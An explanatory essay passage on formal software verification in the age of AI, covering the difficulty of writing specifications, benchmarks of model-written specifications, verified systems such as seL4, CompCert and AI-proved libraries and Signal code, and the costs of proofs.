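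Specifying even a small component requires many decisions. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, someone has to choose whether the theorem is about memory safety, the order in which items leave the queue, or whether one part can block another. They also have to decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory.

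Galois' main evidence comes from the PDF format. PDF has an official standard, many programs that read it and a huge number of example files. But users blame the program when a file won't open, so each program tries to repair faulty files in a slightly different way. In one large collection, Galois could not classify most files as good or bad. It spent several years formalising PDF in a US government project, but the result neither matched what existing programs do nor stated what everyone agreed they should do.

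The PDF case is strong evidence about existing formats with many independent users, but weaker evidence about new software, whose authors can decide what counts as correct before anyone relies on it. A strict new PDF reader could have a clear specification, although it would refuse many files that people want to open. Galois doubts that the benefits of starting every project with a formal specification would usually justify the cost. It also acknowledges that today's specifiable systems became so only through half a century of work on the necessary tools, so more systems could become specifiable.

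Programmers can specify some properties of a program without specifying everything it should do. For example, they can require that a PDF reader never write outside its own memory, whatever file it opens, without agreeing on which files are valid.

### Whether a detailed specification is already code

Another objection is that writing a complete specification amounts to writing the program. Von Hippel and colleagues accept the slogan that "a sufficiently detailed spec is code", reasoning that a plan with no ambiguity left corresponds exactly to the program. They still envision a series of AI agents refining the specification, each starting from a more detailed version than the one before, until the result is a correct program.

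The slogan fails for sorting, where two short conditions fix the output but leave the choice of algorithm open. Compression is an even clearer case. The central requirement is one line, while the program can run to thousands:

> for every input x, decompress(compress(x)) = x

But this requirement does not guarantee a useful program, since one that leaves the data unchanged in both directions meets it without saving any space. The specification cannot also require every output to be shorter than its input. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so two inputs would share an output, and the program could not recover both. A fuller specification would have to state which inputs should shrink and by how much. If other programs must be able to read the compressed files, it would also have to describe the file format. This specification would probably still be much shorter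 than the program, but it would no longer fit on one line.

For a messaging interface, the slogan is closer to the truth. Von Hippel and colleagues name Slack and Apple Notes as examples of ordinary software that is harder to specify than a voting system or a reactor controller. Developers of a messaging app have to decide, for instance, what happens on screen when a new message arrives while the user is reading old ones, and what a reply should show after someone deletes the original message. No general principle determines the answers, so the specification has to list them one by one and may end up about as long as the code that implements them. Some important requirements are still short, such as the rule that only members of a conversation can read its messages.

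A specification can also be code, and it is useful if it is simpler than the program. For example, trying every arrangement of a list until you find one in order is a very slow way to sort, but it clearly defines what a fast sorting program should return. When Yang and colleagues had experts write 164 specifications in the proof assistant Rocq, about 40 percent contained recursive functions that a computer could run. Versions without such functions were longer, less readable and harder to use in proofs.

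### Judging specifications written by language models

Language models could write the specifications, but somebody would then have to judge what they wrote. VeriContest, on which GPT-5.5 scored 57 percent for writing specifications, is one of several attempts to measure this ability. No tool can compare a formula directly with what a person had in mind, so researchers need an indirect test.

Agarwal and colleagues test a specification by running it on examples. Their benchmark, released in May 2026, has 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. An agent reads each problem in English and writes two conditions in Verus, one for valid inputs and one for correct outputs. The researchers extended Verus to turn these conditions into runnable code, which must accept valid inputs and correct answers and reject invalid inputs and wrong answers. The tests include "hacks", inputs that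 contestants devised to break each other's programs. These inputs are good at exposing subtle mistakes.

A specification had to pass every test, and a typical problem had more than 200. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 percent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 percent. Three open models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 percent, partly because they often wrote invalid Verus. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6 percent if the tests had not included cases that a specification must reject, which means that many of its specifications were too weak.

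The models could often solve the problems they failed to specify. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it wrote a wrong specification. The model was also unreliable at checking its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

Wang and colleagues compared tests of this kind with a stricter method, in which Verus tries to prove that the AI's specification is logically equivalent to a reference. They had several AI systems produce 13,716 files, each with a program, a specification and a proof. Verus accepted about half, and of the accepted files:

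- 23.6 percent failed a test on concrete inputs and outputs.
- 67.1 percent passed every available test, but Verus could prove only 63.2 percent of these equivalent to the reference.
- 42.3 percent passed the tests, the comparison with the reference and a check for vacuous conditions.

Some of the other 57.7 percent may have been correct, because Verus can fail to prove an equivalence that holds. Wang and colleagues had firm evidence of a problem, such as a counterexample, for about a quarter of the accepted files. The study also appeared in October 2026 and tested models that were old by then, including GPT-4o and Llama 4. A more lasting result is that models with higher acceptance rates did not reliably write better specifications. With the same software around it, DeepSeek-Reasoner had an acceptance rate 24 percentage points higher than Llama 4's, but its specifications matched the references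 no more often.

The references had mistakes too. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of the 762 as suspicious, and reviewers found probable defects in 36 of those. One reference described a program that should return the smallest number in a list, but it did not require the result to be in the list. Eleven AI-written specifications included this requirement, so they failed the comparison. After the researchers corrected the reference, ten of the eleven were equivalent to it.

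Zeng and colleagues avoid references by comparing the specification with the program. Besides checking that the program P meets the specification, the automatic verifier Dafny tries to prove the converse for every permitted input x:

> if y meets the specification for x, then y = P(x)

Suppose a program returns the larger of a and b, but its specification requires only that the result is at least a. The program passes the first check, but the second fails because many other numbers are also at least a. When Zeng and colleagues applied this test to existing benchmarks, between 43 and 76 percent of the examples passed. Nine of the 50 expert-written examples they sampled had faults that earlier reviewers had missed.

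The method wrongly rejects specifications that deliberately allow several answers, such as any route of the shortest length, and it accepts a wrong program if the specification describes the same wrong behaviour. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which an AI translates the specification back into English for the user to confirm. On their new problems, the best model passed the equivalence test only 2.65 percent of the time, although the models tested were from 2025.

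Yang and colleagues presented a study in 2026 with a success rate that looks even lower. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28 percent of 164 short Python exercises. For each exercise, the model had to prove in Rocq that the specification accepted known correct results, 756 on average, and the specification also had to reject ten wrong ones.

But when the same AI tried to prove that the experts' specifications accepted the correct results, it succeeded for only 30 percent. So the low score mostly reflects how hard the proofs were, and does not show that 72 percent of the specifications were wrong. However, about a fifth of Gemini's specifications failed because Rocq could not compile them.

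The benchmarks tested models from before the summer of 2026. Newer models are much better at proofs and probably write better specifications. But contest problems are an easy case, because they already come with careful English descriptions of valid inputs and correct outputs.

### Translation from natural language

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that faithfully translating mathematics into a formal language is harder than any computational problem. Their argument concerns definitions that may not define anything.

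Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, N and r do not exist. According to Bastounis and colleagues, a faithful translator would have to reject the passage in that case.

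No algorithm can always determine whether N exists, even if computers could tell whether any given program eventually stops (the halting problem). Bastounis and colleagues strengthen this result, placing faithful translation above every level of a standard ranking of unsolvable problems.

Lean does not catch the mistake. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for an empty set. A translation that uses this function sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the theorem.

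The impossibility result has limited practical importance because, like the limits on reactive synthesis, it applies only to methods that must handle every case. People cannot solve the general problem either. A translator can also keep the doubtful assumption as an explicit condition ("if N exists, then the equation holds") without knowing whether N exists. In software, this condition would be a precondition.

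Much of the paper addresses a different question, whether a Lean proof follows the same argument as a proof in English. Bastounis and colleagues show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations differs from the written version in places. They do not dispute that the Lean theorem is correct. Users of verified software rarely need the proof to match a written one, but they need the theorem to state what they want.

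Lean's default values can hide mistakes in software specifications too. A specification might define the average of a list as its sum divided by its length. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so a program that reports an average of 0 for an empty list would satisfy the specification. Having other AI systems check specifications may not catch enough mistakes. Bastounis and colleagues write that in spring 2026 Meta announced Lean translations of 26 mathematics textbooks. AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. One Lean user examined a book with a claimed success rate of 56 percent and could not find any accurate statements in it.

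English is ambiguous, so *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) does not require one authoritative translation. No amount of computation could resolve this ambiguity in ordinary requirements. If a customer asks for "recent orders first", somebody has to choose whether an order counts as recent by its purchase date or its delivery date.

### Helping people state what they want

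Proponents mostly accept that specification is hard and want better tools for it. Von Hippel and colleagues call it the first and biggest obstacle to secure program synthesis. They suggest agents that infer likely requirements from existing code, and interfaces that let people click through a program and write down what they expect each part to do. Another proposed tool would generate varied behaviours, show them to people, and infer requirements from the ones they mark as wrong. Mike Dodds of Galois is setting up a research organisation to work on the problem.

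Showing people examples works well against weak specifications. For the sorting program, a solver could look for an input x with two different outputs that both meet the specification σ:

> σ(x, y) and σ(x, z) and y ≠ z

With only the first condition, the solver might find that both 1, 2, 3 and an empty list are valid outputs for the input 3, 1, 2. A user can reject the empty list without reading any logic. After the user adds the rule about matching entries, the solver finds no second output, which proves that the specification determines the result. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend feeding failed examples back to the AI so that it can revise the specification.

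The user still has to recognise the wrong answer, which is easy for a list of three numbers but may be impossible for the design of an aircraft part. The examples also cover only what the specification mentions, so no pair of outputs would reveal that the program takes 77 years to run.

Tools could also make the translation easier to inspect. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) points out that translating English requirements leaves others nothing to check except informal notes. It proposes machine-checked links between English sentences and formal statements, so that a customer who cannot read logic could follow the connection. The links would help with mistranslation but not with a requirement the customer forgot.

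Many projects will settle for a partial specification. Programmers already use these every day, as tests and types. A type system can rule out whole classes of error. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of a type system that lets a program multiply two matrices only if the number of columns in the first equals the number of rows in the second. But types become awkward for richer requirements. According to the newsletter Computer Things, most type systems can easily ensure that a function for finding the largest member of a set returns a number, but not that the number belongs to the set.

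Von Hippel and colleagues consider fully specifying the critical parts, such as the code that handles credit card data, and leaving the interface design to the AI. They consider this risky because attackers often combine small faults that each look harmless, and even an interface can create a security hole. A partial specification is still useful, but its users need to know what it leaves out, as libcrux shows.

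Von Hippel and colleagues suggest a way for AI to help write specifications while people keep control of them, as Tegmark and Omohundro want. A smaller model that is easier to steer would help people state their requirements, and a more powerful model would write the programs and proofs. The powerful model then could not weaken the theorem it had to prove. People would still have to settle disagreements among themselves. An engineering manager and a product manager can want different things from the same program without either having bad values, as von Hippel and colleagues point out.

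Writing a specification can be useful even before anyone proves a theorem. Galois repeats a common observation in the field that writing the specification uncovers most of a system's bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe a recent example from Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise part of the company's own software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but add that such a run does not show that the corrected code is right.

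## Verified software in real use

Some software in daily use comes with a proof that its code is correct in the respects its specification covers. People produced the earliest examples by hand.

The microkernel seL4 does little more than divide a computer's memory and processor time among programs and pass messages between them. In 2009 a team at the Australian research organisation NICTA completed a proof in Isabelle that seL4's C code follows an abstract specification, which describes how each request should change the kernel's state. The proof implies that the kernel never writes past the end of a buffer. Later proofs showed that a program cannot read or change another program's data without permission.

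The carmaker NIO now uses the seL4 kernel in its vehicles. People wrote the kernel's code themselves. Its proofs assume that the hardware works as modelled and that the start-up code is correct. They don't cover timing, so information might still leak from one program to another through how long an operation takes.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* counts the CompCert compiler among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. CompCert's central theorem is that a compiled program does only what the C source code allows. The theorem applies only to source code with a defined meaning, which excludes, for example, programs that read past the end of an array. The developers wrote most of the compiler and its proof in Rocq. Engineers have used CompCert to compile control software for emergency generators at nuclear power stations.

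In 2011, John Regehr and colleagues published the results of testing CompCert and other C compilers on randomly generated programs. They found errors in every compiler, but CompCert's were all outside the verified part. They found many errors in the other compilers' optimisers, which rewrite programs to make them faster, but none in CompCert's.

HACL* is a library of verified cryptography. Its developers write each algorithm in F*, a language with an automatic verifier, and translate it into C. They prove that the code uses memory safely and computes the same result as the mathematical definition. They also prove that secret data never determines which instructions run or which memory addresses the program reads, since an attacker could otherwise work out a key by measuring delays. These guarantees depend on the verifier, the translation and the C compiler working correctly. Firefox, the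 Linux kernel and Python all use code from HACL*.

Large companies now verify their own cryptography too. In May 2026, as Reinhardt reports, Apple published proofs for its implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The library that contains these implementations runs on 2.5 billion devices. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains why such proofs are useful even when the algorithm is an established standard. Released code contains shortcuts for particular processors and rarely looks like the algorithm in the standard, so programmers can easily introduce mistakes when they implement it.

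### Attack tests on a drone and a helicopter

In 2012 DARPA, the American defence research agency, began a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) to test whether verified software could withstand attackers. At the start, a team of professional hackers could easily take control of the programme's small drone. Engineers then rebuilt its software, writing much of the flight code in a restricted language that rules out common memory errors and compiles to C. The hackers were given the source code and six weeks to attack the new version, but failed to break in.

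The programme also put seL4 on Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. This time the hackers started with control of one part of the onboard computer, which ran unverified software for the camera. They could crash that part but couldn't reach the flight controls from it.

Most of Little Bird's software was unverified, so the test suggests that a small verified kernel can contain attacks on a much larger system if engineers divide the system sensibly. But the test covered only the attacks the hackers thought of, and they worked without today's AI.

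### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

All these projects needed experts to write the proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved properties of 123 existing open-source libraries.

The specifications came from fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source libraries. For each library, programmers write one or more entry points, short pieces of code that take an arbitrary string of bytes and pass it to the library. An entry point for an image library might try to open the bytes as a picture.

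Each entry point implies a claim about all inputs: whatever the bytes are, the library should not crash. A fuzzer can check this for only some of them. There are so many possible inputs under 64 MB that their number has more than 150 million digits. Anthropic and Theorem stated the claim as a theorem instead:

> for every input shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. An assertion is a check that a programmer has put into the code, such as "this list is not empty here". The procedure has four steps:

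1. A compiler turns the entry point and the library into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a relatively simple set of instructions.
2. Software converts the fuzz test into a formal statement about that program.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq.
4. Rocq's proof checker tests the proof against the statement.

Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points, about two per library.

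The theorems are about compiled instructions, so a compiler error cannot invalidate them. The approach also did not require rewriting the libraries in a language designed for verification. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes this as its main advantage.

### The bugs that Claude found

An attempted proof can reveal a bug that fuzzing has missed. Suppose a file gives the position and length of a picture as two 32-bit numbers. Before reading the picture, the library checks that position + length is no larger than the file's size. If the position is 4,294,967,290 and the length is 10, the sum does not fit into 32 bits and wraps around to 4. The check passes, and the library reads memory far outside the file.

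Random inputs rarely contain such a pair of numbers. But to complete the proof, Claude would have to show that every read stays inside the file whenever the check passes. It could not, and the failed step would lead it to the numbers that cause the problem.

OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. Some had gone unnoticed for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory. Claude also found logic errors.

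The fuzz tests spared the researchers much of the difficulty of writing specifications, because programmers had already decided what to test. But the resulting specifications are weak, since a library that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy the theorem. This matters little for existing code, which already does something useful, but it matters for Claude's corrections. A correction could prevent a crash by refusing files that the library used to open, and the theorem would still hold. Maintainers therefore need to review the corrections or test them in other ways.

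Claude also proved a much stronger property of zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel. OpenNET reports that this proof shows the code conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format. Code that ignored its input would not meet that standard.

### What the no-crash theorems leave out

The theorems cover only the code that the entry points call. A library may have hundreds of functions, and the proof would still hold if one that no entry point calls had an error. EconoTimes notes that the results do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs.

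They also assume a simplified computer. The model has a fixed amount of memory, describes how Linux should respond, and runs a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. Many real programs run several threads at once, and these can interfere with each other. OpenNET also lists faulty hardware among the risks the model omits.

The model also excludes dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared code when it starts rather than containing its own copy. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem as acknowledging that most people use these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual standard library on Linux. The proofs instead cover RISC-V programs that use musl, a simpler standard library.

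The same source code usually has the same bugs on every processor, so the proofs are good evidence about the versions people run. But nobody has proved theorems about those versions, which consist of different instructions from the verified ones.

The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 are trying to close this gap. At the end of October they published what Leip believes is the first machine-checked proof about a complete run of an x86 program with glibc. Even a function that compares two pieces of text is much harder to verify in glibc on x86 than in musl on RISC-V. The musl version has 14 instructions, while the glibc version in the proof has 316, with 45 jumps.

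Their theorem still has many conditions. The program is statically linked and single-threaded, and it must run on one particular type of processor. The theorem also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code begins. Leip describes the release as a research preview.

Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's results. EconoTimes reports that the company is publishing the proofs for entry points that needed no code changes, along with specifications that Claude could not prove.

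### A Python interpreter written by Claude

In the work on existing libraries, Claude proved theorems about programs that people had written. Anthropic's project also included a case of verified program synthesis. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust that reads and runs programs written in a subset of Python, and Verus checked a proof that the interpreter follows the subset's rules.

The rules of Python are harder to specify than the order of a sorted list. Most programmers treat CPython, the standard interpreter, as the authority on what a Python program should do. A formal specification can therefore be wrong if it differs from CPython, even if a new interpreter follows the specification perfectly.

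To look for such differences, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95 percent of cases. The remaining 0.05 percent, roughly 850 programs, all involved known special cases.

These tests compare the interpreter with the Python that people use, which the proof cannot do. But random programs may miss combinations that programmers often write.

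A verified interpreter could be a useful foundation for other software, but it cannot make the programs it runs correct. A Python program that uses the wrong tax rate will calculate the wrong tax bill even if the interpreter is correct.

### Verified compression

The Lean version of zlib, lean-zip, is another program that AI wrote and proved correct. De Moura reports that the program passed zlib's test suite before the AI wrote the proof. The AI proved that decompressing compressed data restores the original for any data smaller than one gigabyte.

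This theorem does not show that lean-zip can open a file from another compressor. Showing that would take a proof that lean-zip follows the public standard, like Claude's proof about the Linux kernel.

In a weekend of attacks on lean-zip, Claude found errors only outside the verified code. The experiment's conclusion, quoted by jmason.ie (2026), was that Claude and the fuzzer AFL "had a really hard time finding errors", though a weekend of attacks tests software much less than years of use.

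The developers have since moved part of lean-zip into a separate project for Zstandard, a newer compression format that ImperialViolet (2026) expects to replace gzip as the usual choice. *lean-zstd* (kim-em) describes a decompressor written in Lean with correctness proofs, but the project still uses the existing, unverified C library for compression.

### Signal

Signal Shot, the April 2026 challenge from Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers, is one of two separate projects that have tried to verify Signal. Signal itself is a partner. According to a June presentation by Lean, the challenge aims to verify both the protocol (the rules by which phones exchange encrypted messages) and the Rust code that implements it. The foundation plans to start with abstract models of the protocol and of possible attackers.

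In November, Google DeepMind published proofs about Signal's compiled code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and a team of other agents then wrote the proofs. Lean's proof checker accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. The agents did not write or alter Signal's code.

The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. The first is a handshake that lets two phones agree on a secret key even if someone is watching everything they send. The second, called the Triple Ratchet, then keeps changing the keys as the conversation continues.

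A simplified ratchet shows why the keys have to change. Suppose the phones calculate each new key from the old one with a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

> next key = H(current key)

Phones running Signal delete each key after using it. A thief who steals the fifth key cannot work backwards to the fourth, so earlier messages remain secret, a property called forward secrecy. But the thief can calculate the sixth key and every later one, so the phones also mix in fresh random secrets from time to time. After that, the stolen key no longer reveals new messages, which is called post-compromise security.

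Chaudhuri and colleagues prove both properties. They also prove that the handshake keeps its key secret and that an attacker cannot impersonate a participant. Some of their proofs assume that nobody can decrypt a message without the key. Others are computational, meaning that they account for an attacker's limited computing power and small chance of guessing a key.

VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that the project found no new flaws in the parts it covered. The project's proofs do not cover group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, or side channels such as timing, and they do not protect messages from someone who can read them on an unlocked screen.

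The proofs also do not cover the whole of Signal's library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that they concern a small program, called a harness, that uses the library for conversations between two people. The harness contains unmodified library code, but the code is compiled for 64-bit Arm processors, and a proof about the compiled instructions does not automatically apply to other versions.

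The result is still much stronger than a no-crash theorem, because a messaging program could run forever without crashing and send every message to an eavesdropper. Chaudhuri and colleagues connect the protocol's security to the instructions the processor carries out. They report that nobody had done this before for the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. Their work also answers part of the challenge that Tegmark's foundation set, and shows that AI can verify important existing software if people help specify it.

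### Which kinds of software appear

| Software | Who wrote the program | Who wrote the proof | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, CompCert, HACL* | People | People, with help from software | In vehicles, industry and common software |
| 123 open-source libraries | People, with corrections by Claude | Claude | Widespread, but mostly in versions the proofs don't cover |
| Signal's library | People | DeepMind's agents | In the Signal app, which also contains much unverified code |
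| Python interpreter | Claude | Claude | Research project |
| lean-zip | AI, from an existing C library | AI | Research project |

In the projects with the most users, people wrote the programs before AI wrote any proofs about them. The Python interpreter and lean-zip show that AI can write the program too, but both reproduce existing software. The proof checker con-leche, which mathematicians have already used for real work, also reproduces existing software, in this case Lean's official checker. These programs could be compared with existing ones, which would not be possible for an algorithm that an AI had newly discovered.

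Almost all the verified software is of the kinds that Galois considers specifiable: kernels, compilers, cryptography and programs that read standard formats. There are a few more examples in finance. The blockchain developers at category.xyz proved in Rocq that any transaction their system accepts will be able to pay its processing fee. The rule is clear and numerical, but the proof is about a model of the system, so it does not by itself show that the running code follows the rule.

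Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that AI has made formal verification mainstream and points to a large increase in start-ups working on it. Keles also warns that people mean very different things when they call a system formally verified. In the cases described here, the term can mean that a library does not crash on certain inputs, or that a compiler preserves the meaning of every valid program.

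None of these projects verifies a complete web browser, office program or online shop. Even a verified browser would do little of what people now ask AI to do, such as explain a medical report, translate a letter or work out why a business is losing customers. Signal's verified code can protect a message in transit but can't help someone write it. Somebody still has to decide what a program should do, even if an AI writes it and the Python interpreter runs it. Nobody has yet specified a good translation or useful advice in a form that a proof could use.

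## What verification costs

The proof of the seL4 kernel is about 23 times as long as the kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. If a person works 1,700 hours a year, that is 34,000 hours, or nearly four hours for each line of C. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the proof would have cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of C.

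CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that these proofs took six person-years, and that seL4's developers spent 20 person-years on theirs but thought they could cut that to eight.

Somebody has to write the specification, find the proof, run the checker, and repair the proof whenever the program or its requirements change. AI has made proofs much easier to find and also helps with repairs. It has done less to reduce the work of deciding what to prove, and its long proofs take more work to check.

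### Finding the proof

In an early case with a known working time, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Lean to verify the borrow checker for Move, a language for programs that handle money on a blockchain. The checker rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. According to Lean's June presentation, Sergey produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days with Claude, four or five times as fast as the estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply new proof strategies. Working out how to reason about function calls took two days.

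Sergey used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. By October, newer Claude models were producing far more proof. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs for the 123 open-source libraries come to 180 million lines. At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines per person-year, that would take 18,000 person-years. People would have written shorter proofs, but no team could have done nearly as much. Keles puts the same project at a billion lines, which may include work that Claude discarded.

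| Project | Code | Proof | Proof per unit of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 lines per line of C |
| CompCert, by hand | A C compiler | 8 times the compiler's length | 8 lines per line of compiler |
| One program from the open-source libraries, by Claude | 18,000 machine instructions | 600,000 lines | 33 lines per instruction |
| Functions from the Python interpreter, by Claude | 4,071 functions | 613,318 lines, including a Lean copy of each function | 151 lines per function |

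Claude's proof about a typical library is three times as long as seL4's, although it shows only that a program exits normally.

### Why proofs about machine code are long

The figure of 600,000 lines for 18,000 instructions comes from OpenNET. Proofs about compiled programs are long because one line of source code becomes several instructions, and the proof has to account for each. Suppose a C program adds the price of an item to a running total:

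> total = total + price[i]

The processor first multiplies i by the size of an entry and adds the address where the list of prices begins. It loads the number at the resulting address and adds it to the total. If the total is in memory, the processor also has to load the old value and store the new one.

The proof has to show that the address calculation does not wrap around, that the address lies inside the list, and that storing the total changes nothing else. In C, "total" and "price" are names for separate things, but in machine code both are addresses in the same memory, so the proof must establish that they don't overlap.

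Every program also contains code that its programmer didn't write. A C program, for example, starts by running part of the standard library. Leip found that this start-up code uses about ten times as many different instructions with glibc on x86 as with musl, a simpler library, on RISC-V. Even a trivial program therefore needs a long proof. Leip thinks the extra length is worthwhile because nobody has to read the proof or trust the compiler.

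Proofs about source code avoid much of this. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 copied functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean line by line and proved theorems about the copies. The copies could contain mistakes, so agents tested each one against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November the project had covered 16 percent of the interpreter.

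### The price in tokens

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose an agent uses 100 million tokens to prove one theorem about a library. At an average price of $5 per million tokens, the proof costs:

> 100 × $5 = $500

At $25 per million tokens, a proof that uses 100 million tokens costs $2,500. Proving the 239 theorems about open-source libraries would cost between about $120,000 and $600,000. Failed attempts and the engineers' salaries would add to this, but the token bill would still be far below the $4 million assumed for seL4.

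A better measure would compare the cost of a verified program with the cost of the same program without a proof. *please measure verification burden* proposes such a ratio, with tokens as one possible unit. It reports that project managers have long relied on "unprincipled anecdotes" and rough guesses for human work. The ratio matters because AI has made ordinary programming cheaper too. If an agent can write a program for $10, a $500 proof is cheap by historical standards but makes the verified program cost 51 times as much as the unverified one.

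### Specifying and checking

DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. These contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. A reviewer reading 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read the trusted lines.

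The proof checker and the description of the processor can be reused for other programs. Leip expects the effort of producing them to be spread over many projects, while each new program needs its own statement of what to prove.

That statement still takes human judgement. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. But a formal model can be useful before anyone completes a proof, and Tolmach and Klaus suggest using it as a reference for testing later versions of the software.

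Checking proofs is usually the least demanding part of verification. The proofs about open-source libraries are 14 times as long in total as the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which needed an unusually powerful machine to check. But they consist of many separate theorems, so different computers can check them at the same time.

### Repairing proofs

Programs change, and a proof about the old version may not apply to the new one. Suppose a bank has proved that no account can fall below zero:

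> balance ≥ 0

The bank then introduces overdrafts of up to $500, so the requirement becomes:

> balance ≥ −500

The proof about withdrawals has to change, and so does every other proof that relied on balances never being negative. A programmer or an agent can fix some of them by replacing a number, but others fail because the program is now wrong. For example, if one function stores balances in a 64-bit type without negative numbers, an overdraft of one cent becomes a credit of about 18 quintillion cents. The failed proof would reveal this before any customer noticed, but the bank could not release a verified version until someone had fixed the function.

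Dividing a program into parts reduces how much proof has to be redone when the program changes. If each function has its own specification, the functions that call it rely only on that specification. A programmer who makes one function faster without changing its specification has to redo only the proof of that function. Proofs about machine code lose some of this advantage, because a new version of the compiler can produce different instructions from the same source code, which may break a proof.

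Delay can matter as much as price, and many programmers would give up on a slow proof even if it were free. A mathematician can wait a week for a proof that nobody will need to repeat, but a programmer may change a program and its requirements several times a day. If the tests take five minutes and a new proof takes three hours, the programmer can test dozens of versions a day but verify only two or three.

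The delay is already short for small programs. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely needed more than ten minutes to prove a theorem from VeriContest. But the proofs about compiled libraries are thousands of times longer than a typical VeriContest proof.

### Larger programs

The essay on cyber resilience estimates that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the program's length. It combines two findings from the limited data available: the length of a proof grows with the square of the specification's length, and the specification grows in proportion to the code. Taking seL4 as roughly 10,000 lines, the effort for a program of n lines is:

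> 20 person-years × (n / 10,000)²

A program of 100,000 lines would then take 2,000 person-years. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4. Even with the lower figure of eight person-years for seL4, verifying Linux would take 8 × 4,000², or 128 million person-years.

If this rule holds, making proof work 100 times faster lets the same team verify a program only ten times larger. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses 7,500 person-years, an estimate of the work that went into the Linux kernel by 2008, as the most effort anyone might put into verifying a program. It concludes that people could verify about 100,000 lines without AI, 500,000 with a tenfold speed-up and a million with a hundredfold one.

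The rule is based on few projects, and the essay takes its cost estimate from seL4 alone. The rule also may not apply to a program that can be split into independent parts. Ten such parts of 10,000 lines each would take 200 person-years under the same formula, a tenth of the effort for a single program of 100,000 lines. Operating systems are hard to split this way because their parts share so much data.

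AI has already made some of these estimates out of date. The essay suggests verifying the compression library zlib, which has 55,000 lines and would take 605 person-years by the formula. Claude has since proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the public standard. That version may be much smaller, but the same project also covered 123 libraries.

### Who would pay

A company pays for a proof now and benefits only if it would otherwise have suffered from a bug. Suppose a proof costs $50,000 and removes a 2 percent chance of losing $1 million. The expected saving is:

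> 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000

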